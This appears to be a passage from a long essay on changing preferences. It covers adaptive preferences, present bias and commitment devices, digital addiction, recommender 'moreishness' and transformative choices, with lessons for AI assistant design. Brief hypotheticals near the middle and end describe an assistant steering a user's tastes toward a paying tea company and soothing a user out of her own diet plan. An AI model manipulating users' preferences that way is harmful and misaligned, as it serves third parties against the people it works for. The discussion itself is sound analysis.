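Von Weizsäcker tells a similar story about a man who sells his piano for €500, finds that he misses it, and buys an equivalent one for €700. Von Weizsäcker calls the man's preferences anti-adaptive, because he values a thing more once he no longer has it. Von Weizsäcker argues that learning and natural selection would eliminate such preferences, since they leave people open to exploitation. The argument works less well for the three options, because the man can learn from regretting each sale, while the influencer's customer has no regrets to learn from. At every stage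 the customer prefers what they have just bought to what they gave up, so they would discover the problem only by looking at their bank statement.

### Projects that people reject beforehand

Von Weizsäcker extends the theory from individuals to public projects such as a bridge. People who get used to the bridge want to use it more, so if it was worth building by their earlier preferences, it is also worth having by their later ones. He states this generally as Theorem 3, under further assumptions about citizens' rights and about how their preferences combine. The converse does not hold, because some projects that people would approve once they were used to them are rejected beforehand and never built. Von Weizsäcker concludes that a society which decided everything by majority vote would stagnate.

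He thinks markets escape this through "preference entrepreneurs", who launch a product that most people would have voted against and count on them to change their minds. His main example is Steve Jobs. Once customers buy the product in large numbers, their choices show that they now approve of it.

That approval is weaker evidence than it looks, even in von Weizsäcker's model. Suppose a new supplier takes over the tea drinker's office kitchen, and she goes from 4 teas and 4 coffees a week to 12 teas and 1 coffee. She would have refused this change beforehand (the score is 4.33). Once she is used to it, she would also refuse to go back (3.25), so the supplier could cite her approval. But V has fallen from 16 to 12. No improvement sequence leads from her old habits to the new ones, whereas six small steps, each of which she would welcome, lead from the new habits back to the old. She would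 also approve afterwards of a change that raised V, so her approval doesn't show whether V rose or fell.

### Do preferences follow this law?

Von Weizsäcker cites much evidence that people come to favour what they have. People value things more once they own them, and they stick with defaults. Prussian kings had to push their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects later preferred them. To explain why someone who has eaten meat for three days wants fish, he measures consumption over a period long enough for the craving for variety to even out. This is reasonable for food, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always lengthen the period. He also counts repeat purchases as support whatever causes them, including the expense or trouble of switching to another product. But a customer may stay with a bank because moving an account is tedious, without having come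 to like the bank.

In his 2014 comment *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg accepts that the condition captures important features of human psychology. But he argues that habits often depend on rewards and that the theory does not distinguish the reward a person gets from an activity from the preference for it. He is also unconvinced by what von Weizsäcker treats as indirect proof, that behaviour would be unpredictable and institutions unstable if preferences were anti-adaptive. Vanberg replies that institutions change all the time, and that ruling out anti-adaptive preferences leaves many other possibilities. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, from the same journal issue, von Weizsäcker maintains that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences favour the status quo.

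### Is the end of the path better than its beginning?

The Improvement Axiom seems more plausible for a child who learns to love the piano than for Vanberg's examples, alcohol and tobacco. Each further drink can be welcome to someone with the habit they have by then, and the condition fits drinkers well, but a sober person told about the whole sequence might decline it. Vanberg also notes that the axiom concerns people's preferences between whole sequences of baskets, while the rest of the theory concerns how they rank individual baskets. Even if people prefer the sequence, its last basket is not necessarily better than its first.

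If an economist nevertheless treats V as the true ranking, the woman who refuses 20 teas and 2 coffees counts as mistaken about her own interests, and a government might feel entitled to impose the jump. Vanberg thinks this would betray the respect for free choice that von Weizsäcker started from. That respect leads him to an alternative in the work of the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg. Buchanan asked what rules and procedures for making choices would have the voluntary agreement of the people concerned, and did not try to rank the outcomes. Under Viktor Vanberg's "choice individualism", individuals must be allowed to choose, whether or not there is a correct ranking of their options. Neither idea requires preferences to be status-quo-favouring.

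Von Weizsäcker had already partly answered the worry about coercion. He holds that the later effects of a project are legitimate because free citizens bring them about within their rights, whatever the material result, and he acknowledges that this departs from judging by consequences alone. On that reading, a higher V means that a voluntary route exists, but it doesn't permit anyone to bypass that route. One of his examples shows a difficulty with the agreed rules themselves. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care. If living under a rule makes people favour it, their agreement to the rule is subject to the same influence as their taste for tea.

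### Getting stuck

Theorem 2 assumes that people settle at the same basket whatever tastes they start with, and von Weizsäcker concedes that this often fails. He says that with two goods a function V still exists, but a person may settle at one basket when they could afford another with a higher V. They stay because every small change they can afford looks worse to them, and the improvement sequence to the better basket begins with baskets they cannot afford. They could borrow, follow the sequence to a point just short of the better basket, and repay the loan from what they then save, but most people in this position would not know they could do this.

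For von Weizsäcker, quitting smoking may be an improvement path that a smoker lacks the willpower to follow without help. This weakens the objection about tobacco, but it does not explain why the path into smoking should have counted as an improvement.

Advertisers can exploit such resting places. Von Weizsäcker sees no reason to call the preferences people had before an advertisement their true ones, so he does not object to persuasion in itself. He would object to advertising that keeps people at an inferior resting place if they would not be there without it. This test is as hard to apply as the inaction baseline for AI systems. His 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, keeps the main theory and devotes a whole part to how people influence each other's tastes, including through imitation and advertising.

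### What an AI designer could use

The most practical use of this work is to check for cycles. A developer could find out what users who have settled into each option would choose next, draw an arrow from that option to every option those users prefer to it, and look for loops. Confirming that users are glad of each change would not be enough, because a person going from A to B to C and back to A is glad every time. Most of what an assistant or a recommender system offers comes as separate options, so the theorems do not rule out loops. The data would also be hard to get, because tastes take time to settle and each user follows only one path.

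Designers may also like that the approach is modest. Von Weizsäcker asks only whether the next change is an improvement and gives up the search for the best possible state of society, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering. An assistant built this way could help someone acquire a taste for vegetables or chamber music without a theory of what that person should ultimately want.

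But in the 2013 model, a person's tastes depend only on their own past consumption. An assistant can also change tastes by talking, so tastes may not follow consumption in the way the theorems require. The model also has no third party who chooses the path. From 4 teas and 4 coffees, an assistant could lead the woman, by steps she welcomes, to 20 teas and 2 coffees or just as easily to 2 teas and 20 coffees. V is 40 in both cases, and once she had settled into either habit, she would refuse to switch to the other. If a tea company pays for the assistant, she will probably end up with the tea habit, and V gives no reason to object.

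## Savers and smokers who do not keep to their plans

Von Weizsäcker's tea drinker changes her ranking because of what she has been drinking. A ranking can also reverse merely because a date has come closer. On Sunday, a woman would rather go for a run on Tuesday evening than spend it on the sofa, so she plans to run. On Tuesday she prefers the sofa, although she has learned nothing new and acquired no new habit, and nobody has manipulated her. Economists call it time inconsistency when people reject their own earlier plans in this way.

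### Why people abandon their own plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it. He imagined a person with a fixed stock to use up over a known period, who foresees their future needs and means perfectly. At time τ, this person chooses the plan that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

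Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Calendar dates may matter too. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but this causes no conflict because the date of his birthday is fixed. Distance can cause conflict because the weight he gives a date changes as the date gets closer.

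Suppose a man has 210 to spend over three years. He gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.6 and the year after 0.5. If his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his spending, his best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so he plans to spend 100, 60 and 50. A year later he has 110 left. The second year is now the present and gets a weight of 1, while the third gets 0.6. He therefore spends 68.75 instead of 60 and leaves 41.25 for the last year.

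He would have kept to his plan if the weights had been 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because each year would count half as much as the one before it, whichever year he judged from. Strotz proved that a person will always confirm their earlier plan only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with each unit of time, so that λ(t) = kᵗ. Economists call this exponential discounting.

Strotz described two strategies for everyone else. The first is precommitment, in which people restrict their later choices or arrange a penalty for breaking their plan. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. The second is consistent planning, in which people reject any plan they know they will not carry out and choose the best of the rest. He thought people avoid committing themselves more often because they are unsure of their future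 tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

Strotz's formula for consistent planning was wrong in general. He thought a consistent planner would behave like someone who always discounts at the rate they now apply to the nearest moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this treats later spending as fixed, when later selves will divide up whatever reaches them. With yearly decisions, Strotz's rule would give the man weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, and he would spend about 107 in the first year. But if he knows that next year he will split what is left in the ratio 1 to 0.6, his best choice is to spend 100, the same as he would without any foresight. Pollak showed that people with and without foresight always make the same choice when satisfaction is logarithmic. Knowing his own weakness therefore doesn't make this man save more, though he would still value a way to lock the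 money away.

### Present bias

Most later work uses a simpler set of weights, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997. The present counts in full, and every later payoff is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1:

U = u₀ + β · (δ·u₁ + δ²·u₂ + δ³·u₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting, and we set it to 1 in the next example. People keep to their plans if β is 1 and have a present bias if β is lower.

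Suppose a run takes the woman 6 units of effort on Tuesday and brings her 8 units of benefit on Wednesday, and her β is 0.5. On Monday, both are in the future, so the run is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 and she plans to go. On Tuesday, the effort is immediate and counts in full. The run is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so she stays at home.

A fine of more than 2, payable on the spot, would make her go for the run. But to set it correctly, she has to know how biased she will be. If she thinks her β is 0.7, she expects the run to be worth −0.4 on the day and might think a fine of 0.5 is enough. On Tuesday she stays at home and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than someone who never noticed the problem and so never set a fine.

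### Two explanations of the same cigarette

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, builds on Stigler and Becker's account of heroin. In their model, a smoker's utility u(c, S) depends on current smoking, c, and a stock of past smoking, S, which grows with each cigarette and fades over time. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable. This reproduces tolerance and craving without any change in u. The smoker discounts exponentially and foresees the consequences, so if he smokes, smoking is his best option, and only harm to other people could justify a tax.

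Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept this account of habit in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) but gave the smoker a present bias. They found that smokers respond to tax increases that American states have passed but not yet put into effect. Economists had taken such foresight as support for Becker and Murphy. But a smoker with present bias still cares somewhat about the future, and so will also cut down if smoking now would strengthen a habit that is about to become more expensive.

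In this example, a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure now and does 15 units of harm one period later. One smoker discounts at a constant rate, multiplying by 0.6 for each period of delay. The other discounts only by a β of 0.6.

| | Value when the cigarette is at hand | Value one period earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discounting | 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = +0.6 |
| Present bias | 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1 | 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 |

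Both smoke, and a tax of 2 on the cigarette would stop them. The first smoker would lose a cigarette he wanted in advance and still wants. The second had planned not to smoke, and judged by that plan, the tax would save him from a net harm of 5. An economist who saw only their purchases could not tell which smoker the tax would help.

The two differ in what they would choose in advance. The second would pay to have his cigarettes locked away, while the first would find the lock useless. Researchers have therefore tested who accepts an offer of a commitment device, an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices.

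### Locked accounts in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each client picked a month or an amount, and could not withdraw money until that month came or the savings reached that amount. The bank made exceptions only for emergencies such as medical bills. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one, so a client who wanted only to save had no financial reason to accept the restriction.

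Of the 710, 202 opened an account. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked money box that only the bank could open. The survey had asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were more impatient when choosing between now and later than between two future dates were more likely to open an account. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant.

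A year later, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The percentage is large because the starting balances were small. The increase came to 411 pesos, or about eight dollars. Some of it may have come from giving the account a purpose, such as Christmas or school fees, rather than from the lock.

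The demand for locks also doesn't prove that people have present bias. Ashraf and colleagues point out that models of temptation predict the same demand. In these models, a person wants cake out of the house because resisting it is unpleasant, even if they would always succeed. But the demand does count against explaining the women's survey answers as just noise or uncertainty about the future, since neither would make anyone want a lock.

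In another Philippine trial, of 913 people on low incomes, Anett John offered some participants an account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for not keeping to it. *When Commitment Fails*, a summary of the trial by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that 27% of those offered this account took it up, compared with 42% for an account that only restricted withdrawals. Average savings at the bank rose considerably, but 55% of those who opened the instalment account defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems, like the woman who fined herself 0.5 for missing a run. A person's decision to adopt a commitment device is therefore not enough to show that it will help them.

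### Saving more tomorrow, and keeping less of it

American employers have tried a gentler form of commitment. Under Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pension. They give up nothing when they agree, and their take-home pay need not fall later. In the first company to try the plan, 78% of those offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Participants' saving rose from 3.5% of income to 13.6% in 40 months.

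The employees could leave whenever they liked, so the plan relies on inertia as well as commitment. Those who joined also chose to, and may have been readier to save than those who refused. Many employers have since made enrolment and yearly increases automatic for everyone who doesn't opt out. More employees take part as a result, but an employee's saving no longer shows that they ever planned to save.

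Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated how much automatic enrolment and automatic increases add to saving in the long run. They studied nine firms that applied these policies only to new employees, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2% where enrolment was already automatic. At firms that introduced both together, saving rose by 0.8% of income. The average effect across the nine firms was 77% smaller than the researchers got by extrapolating from the first year, as the early studies would suggest doing.

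Several things reduced the effect. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically caught up by raising their own contributions. Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of their pension balances in cash. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. The nine firms may not be typical, and acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, a large pension administrator. Even when Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's rates, the combined policy added only 1.1% of income.

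*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane 2025) found the same fading in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. The gains from automatic enrolment were clear after 12 months but modest after 36. Choukhmane could reproduce the pattern by assuming that changing their contributions costs people about $250 in money or trouble. If so, many employees may stay with a default because they don't think changing it is worth the trouble, and their staying is weak evidence of what they want. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter 2024), a review of this research, adds that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

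Some people may cash out a pension on impulse, against their long-run plan. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which the same present bias that makes automatic saving work at first undoes it once people can get at the money. But someone who has just lost a job may need the money for rent, and would have planned to use it that way if asked beforehand.

### Time limits on a phone

Social media is a better test, because researchers can record use minute by minute and ask people what they intended. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested separately for habit and self-control problems.

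To test whether use was habit-forming, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour the participants cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, it stayed 19 minutes a day below the control group's for three weeks, and 12 minutes below for the next three. Using less now leads people to use less later, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts.

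To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person could not immediately override it. Without being paid to, 78% of the group set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people without self-control problems would have no reason to do.

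The experiment also tested foresight. Participants knew about the payments three weeks before they began. A rational addict would start cutting down at once, since a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect, but they cut down little, if at all, in advance, by about 12% of what full foresight would imply. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but largely ignore it when they pick up the phone. This is the projection bias that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, and it counts against applying Becker and Murphy's model to phones, even though the model is right about habit.

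From these results they estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if people had no self-control problems. This is more than double the effect of the limits, because each minute of unplanned use also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on the model's form. The surveys had also guided people towards limits that matched their stated ideals, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would probably reduce use less.

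In a 2026 policy brief with almost the same title, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said they did not want to change their phone use. The payments slightly improved an index of well-being, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The brief also stresses that habit alone need not make anyone worse off, because it may reflect learning, as with Marshall's music lover.

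### Siding with the long-run self

In most of this work, economists judge people's lives by the plans they make in advance. They set β to 1, so the run is worth 8 − 6 = +2 and the woman should go. On this view, β affects what people do but not what is good for them. The usual defence is that the plan is more representative of the person. If we ask the woman about Tuesday's run on Saturday, Sunday or Monday, she gives the same answer, and she disagrees only on Tuesday evening.

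This rule does not always favour prudence. Strotz mentions a miser who goes on saving for an expense he plans but keeps postponing. He plans to spend the money, so under the rule he should spend it.

One objection is that Monday's self may find it easy to be strict because Tuesday's self has to do the running. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of brothers who take turns controlling the family estate, each with his own favourites. He concludes that "consumer sovereignty has no meaning" here, since there is no single consumer whose wishes could be sovereign. For practical purposes, he still suggests trusting people's decisions about dates at least a couple of years away and worrying about decisions that bring pleasure now but leave them worse off later. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead gives every self some weight, using a weighted average of a person's selves.

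A deeper objection is that time inconsistency need not be a mistake. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that someone who truly looks ahead cares about their overall well-being at every later time, and so cannot be time consistent. Suppose, for example, that a woman's well-being today equals today's pleasure plus 0.5 times tomorrow's well-being plus 0.1 times the well-being of the day after. Tomorrow's pleasure then has a weight of 0.5. The next day's pleasure has a weight of 0.35, because it counts both through tomorrow's well-being (0.5 × 0.5) and directly (0.1). Today she therefore values the next day's pleasure at 70% of tomorrow's, but when tomorrow comes she will value it at only 50%.

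Today, she values the day after tomorrow 70% as much as tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, she will value the following day only 50% as much as the present. She will therefore revise her plans in favour of the present, as someone with present bias does. But she does so because she cares directly about more of her future, so it would be odd to call the revision a failure of self-control.

It is also easy to mistake the effects of other people's circumstances for impulsiveness. Strotz thought poor Americans were failing to plan when they went on sprees after pay-day or overheated their homes while they had money for coal. The writers he cited for these observations blamed this behavior on the anxiety of living on a low and irregular income. An economist who sides with the long-run self has to work out what that self wants, and may supply their own preferences instead.

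### Counting only unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid choosing between a person's selves. They consider how people choose among the same options under different conditions, including at different times. They call one option unambiguously better than another if, in every situation that counts, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

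The rule cannot rank the woman's two options, because she chooses the run on Monday and the sofa on Tuesday. If the run brought 14 units of benefit instead of 8, she would choose it on both days (0.5 × 14 − 6 = +1 on Tuesday), and the run would be unambiguously better. If it brought only 5, she would choose the sofa on both days. The rule cannot rank the options whenever the benefit is between 6 and 12. For a β of 0.8, that range is only 6 to 7.5, so the rule is least useful for the people with the worst self-control problems.

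Giving no verdict is reasonable here, since the woman's choices conflict. But whoever designs her phone or pension must still decide what it does on Tuesday evening. Counting more situations can also remove verdicts but never add them. If an app found one late-night screen on which people choose to keep scrolling, stopping would no longer count as unambiguously better for them, even if they chose to stop in every other situation.

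Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their 2004 model of addiction, they had treated drug use triggered by environmental cues as a mistake. Discarding choices on these grounds could restore the verdict against the late-night screen, but only with evidence about how people's minds work when they see it, not just disapproval of what they chose. The long-run rule treats every impulsive choice as a mistake without requiring such evidence, which makes it more useful but harder to defend.

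Some designs make the choice of rule matter less. In the phone experiment, some participants could override a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not override it at all. Allcott and colleagues explain that a short delay may be enough if temptation fades quickly, because the person is then deciding about the near future rather than the present. A delay still lets someone use the app for a good reason, and it allows for the uncertainty that Strotz thought kept people from binding themselves.

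### Recommenders that serve impulses

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that recommender systems misjudge what people want because they infer it from what people do. A party host makes the same mistake by refilling an empty bowl of crisps when some of the guests may be hoping that the host will take it away. To show that the mistake does not require greed, the paper assumes a platform that cares only about its users' good but can observe only how long they stay.

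In their model, an impulsive side and a considered side of the user share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the considered side still has a use for another, and p the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches p/(1 − p) more that they did not want. If each wanted item is worth v and the time it takes is worth W, a session has these expected values:

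length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here is measured by the person's considered preferences, which also determine whether the person visits. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
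| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows look the same to the platform, although one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. If the platform makes its content any more moreish than in the fourth row, the user's considered side foresees a loss, and the user stops visiting. The platform would see its most engaged users get steadily more engaged and then suddenly quit.

Removing everything that appeals to impulse would be wrong. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, more moreish items are also better ones. If v rises from 2 to 2.4 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, the utility of a session rises from 5 to 6, even though the user watches an unwanted item. They also prove that the content that holds people longest can differ from the content that is best for them in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it keeps them interested for longer while giving them less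 per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

They suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing this with how long they did. If a user wanted five items and watched nine, the difference shows the effect of p, which can't be seen from session length alone. But the platform should not simply minimise this gap, because people who never visit have no gap either.

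All of this openly favors the long-run self, which is reasonable for an assistant to do in the first version of Alice's story, because she made her plan when she was calm and foresaw the request that would conflict with it. The assistant could wait twenty minutes before ordering the burger, or ask her the next morning whether the instruction still stands. If she renews it each morning even though she breaks it each evening, she has a stable plan for the assistant to support.

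In the second version, the assistant has soothed her until she no longer plans to eat well. On Sunday she chooses the burger for Tuesday's dinner, and on Tuesday she chooses it again. She would pay nothing for a lock and reports no regret. The burger passes the long-run rule because it is now her plan, and it also passes the unambiguous-choice rule unless her earlier choices still count. Allcott and colleagues face a related difficulty with adolescents, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them and so may have little use for a device that enforces such views.

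The model of the recommender has the same weakness, because it assumes that content never changes what the considered side wants. Suppose a platform gradually persuaded people that an evening without videos was wasted, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. They would watch ten items instead of five and want every one of them. The survey would show no unwanted viewing, and their utility, as calculated by the formula, would double.

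## Choosing to become a vampire or a parent

The woman who planned to run on Tuesday knew from experience what both a run and an evening on the sofa were like. Other choices lead to a life that the person has never experienced and that will change what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people cannot choose them rationally in the way they usually try to.

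Paul's best-known example is a one-time offer to become a vampire. In her recorded talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the vampires are immortal and very strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already accepted and say it is the best thing they ever did. When you ask them what it is like, they answer that no human could understand.

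### From the vampire to the child

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the same reasoning to people deciding whether to have their first child:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good and how likely each outcome is, and picks the option with the highest expected value. The estimates may be rough.
2. People who are deciding whether to have a child mainly consider what being a parent would be like for them.
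3. Nobody can know what a radically new kind of experience is like before having it.
4. Having a first child is a radically new kind of experience.
5. A childless person therefore cannot estimate, even roughly, how good being a parent would be for them.
6. So they cannot rationally choose to have a child because of what they think it would be like. They cannot rationally choose to remain childless for that reason either.

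The third step relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known whether the sight would delight or terrify her. Similarly, some people adore durian, while others say eating it is like eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot choose between it and pineapple based on which taste they prefer. They can flip a coin to choose a fruit, but few people would decide whether to have a child that way.

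For the fourth step, Paul points to pregnancy, birth, hormonal changes and attachment to one particular child. She thinks looking after a niece is too different to teach anyone what these are like.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But these rules require the person to know how good or bad each outcome would be. Listing "durian tastes delicious" and "durian tastes disgusting" as the possible outcomes doesn't help, because the person also needs to know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

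### Knowing the outcome and still not knowing what to choose

Paul raises another problem, which would remain even if people could foresee everything. She imagines someone who loves their life without children and doesn't want to be a parent. All the research indicates, and all their friends say, that they would come to love parenthood and rate it far above their present life.

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
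|---|---|---|
| Judged by the preferences they have now | 8 | 3 |
| Judged by the preferences they would have as a parent | 4 | 10 |

This person knows every number in the table, but decision theory has no rule for choosing which row to use. If they choose whichever outcome will satisfy them more once they are living it, they will have a child, because 10 is more than 8. Paul objects that they would then be giving up their present self for a more satisfied replacement. If they go by their present preferences, they will stay childless and ignore how glad they would have been as a parent. In a post for Oxford University Press, Paul raises the same problem for the vampire choice, asking whether the human's or the vampire's assessment should decide who the person becomes.

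Comparing the 10 with the 8 also requires measuring satisfaction across different tastes, which von Weizsäcker wanted to avoid. His improvement sequences don't help here, because there is no halfway point between having no child and having one.

### What Paul rules out, and what she proposes

In a passage from her book, quoted by Rushton in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says you cannot make an informed and rational choice to have a child by imagining what it would be like to have your child, assigning a value to what you imagine, and basing your preferences on that. She considers this the normal procedure in affluent Western societies. She rules out only this procedure and does not claim that having children is irrational. People once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and she accepts that a choice made for such reasons can be rational.

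She proposes that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Someone who wants this can rationally choose the new life, even if it turns out badly.

*Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024), a survey of the debate, reports that few philosophers accepted Paul's proposal. Paul had argued that the unknown value of living as a parent might outweigh every other reason, in which case it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Her proposal also doesn't help someone choose between having a child and entering a monastery, since both would be discoveries. And curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child.

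### Probabilities, testimony and statistics

Pettigrew accepts that people may not know how much they will value a new experience, but thinks decision theory can handle this. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, he suggests reformulating the theory, and he sets out the idea in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. A person can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they are uncertain about the weather. They assign probabilities to combinations of a state of the world, S, and a utility function, U, that they might turn out to have. The value of an act A is then

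V(A) = Σ p(S and U) · U(A and S)

Suppose a woman is sure that a life without children would be worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 50% chance that parenthood would be worth 12, a 30% chance that it would be worth 4, and a 20% chance that it would be worth −6. The expected value of parenthood is 6 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 6, which is more than 5, so she should have a child. She can work this out without being able to imagine any of the three outcomes.

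Paul admits that one can set up the decision like this, but she thinks the uncertainty would be enormous. She also thinks the choice would no longer be authentic, because the woman would not be choosing based on her own view of the life ahead. This reply concedes a good deal, because although many people want to choose authentically, it is not irrational to rely on good odds without being able to picture the outcome.

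Other people's testimony is one source for the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It would be rational to look. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can also learn about parenthood by helping to raise a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Paul replies that someone with enough experience of this kind may already know what parenthood is like, so a first child would not be transformative for them. This reply preserves her definition, but her argument may then not apply to anyone who grew up looking after small children.

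Sarah Moss points out a difficulty with relying on testimony. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural cannot conclude that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is one half. Parenthood is even harder to predict from testimony, because nobody is sure which characteristics affect how a person will experience it.

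The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) that people can nevertheless choose rationally by extrapolating from older people who resemble them. Paul had answered this kind of proposal in her 2015 paper. In the survey data she cites, no group of parents, whether grouped by income, education, gender or marital status, reported higher emotional well-being than people without children. Psychological studies gave more mixed results, and in one, fathers were more satisfied with their lives but mothers were not. If Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, it would be bizarre for her to drop the idea because of these averages. They are also a doubtful guide for her because many of the people in them chose whether to have children, and may have wanted different things than she does.

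According to Villiger, Paul later allowed an exception for heroin, which she thinks a person can rationally and authentically refuse without having tried, because science shows so clearly that it would be bad for them. If so, parenthood differs from heroin mainly in how good the evidence is. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Both points weaken the claim that people cannot make even a rough estimate.

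These replies do much less to address changing preferences. Testimony and statistics show how much people value parenthood once they are parents, which fills in the lower row of the table but doesn't show that the lower row should count. Gelman rightly remarks that people deciding about a second child already know what having one is like, but having the first may already have changed what they want. Likewise, if the mystery box worked by making people care about nothing except looking into it, their unanimous praise would be no reason to look.

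Pettigrew treats this as a separate problem, and the examples in his blog post suggest that the answer depends on what is at stake. If you love Disney water parks but know you will have lost interest in 20 years, he thinks you should not pay £100 now to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one. But if you expect to become hostile to immigration, and can decide today which immigration policy your country will have in 20 years, he thinks you should follow your present values because you consider the later ones mistaken. Parenthood resembles neither case, since it matters much more than a day at a water park and neither way of life is a mistake. He later addressed such cases with his weighted average of a person's selves.

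### Decisions that change the person deciding

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem of changing preferences before Paul did. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. People normally judge their options by those beliefs and desires, so they have no fixed standard for judging an option that would replace them.

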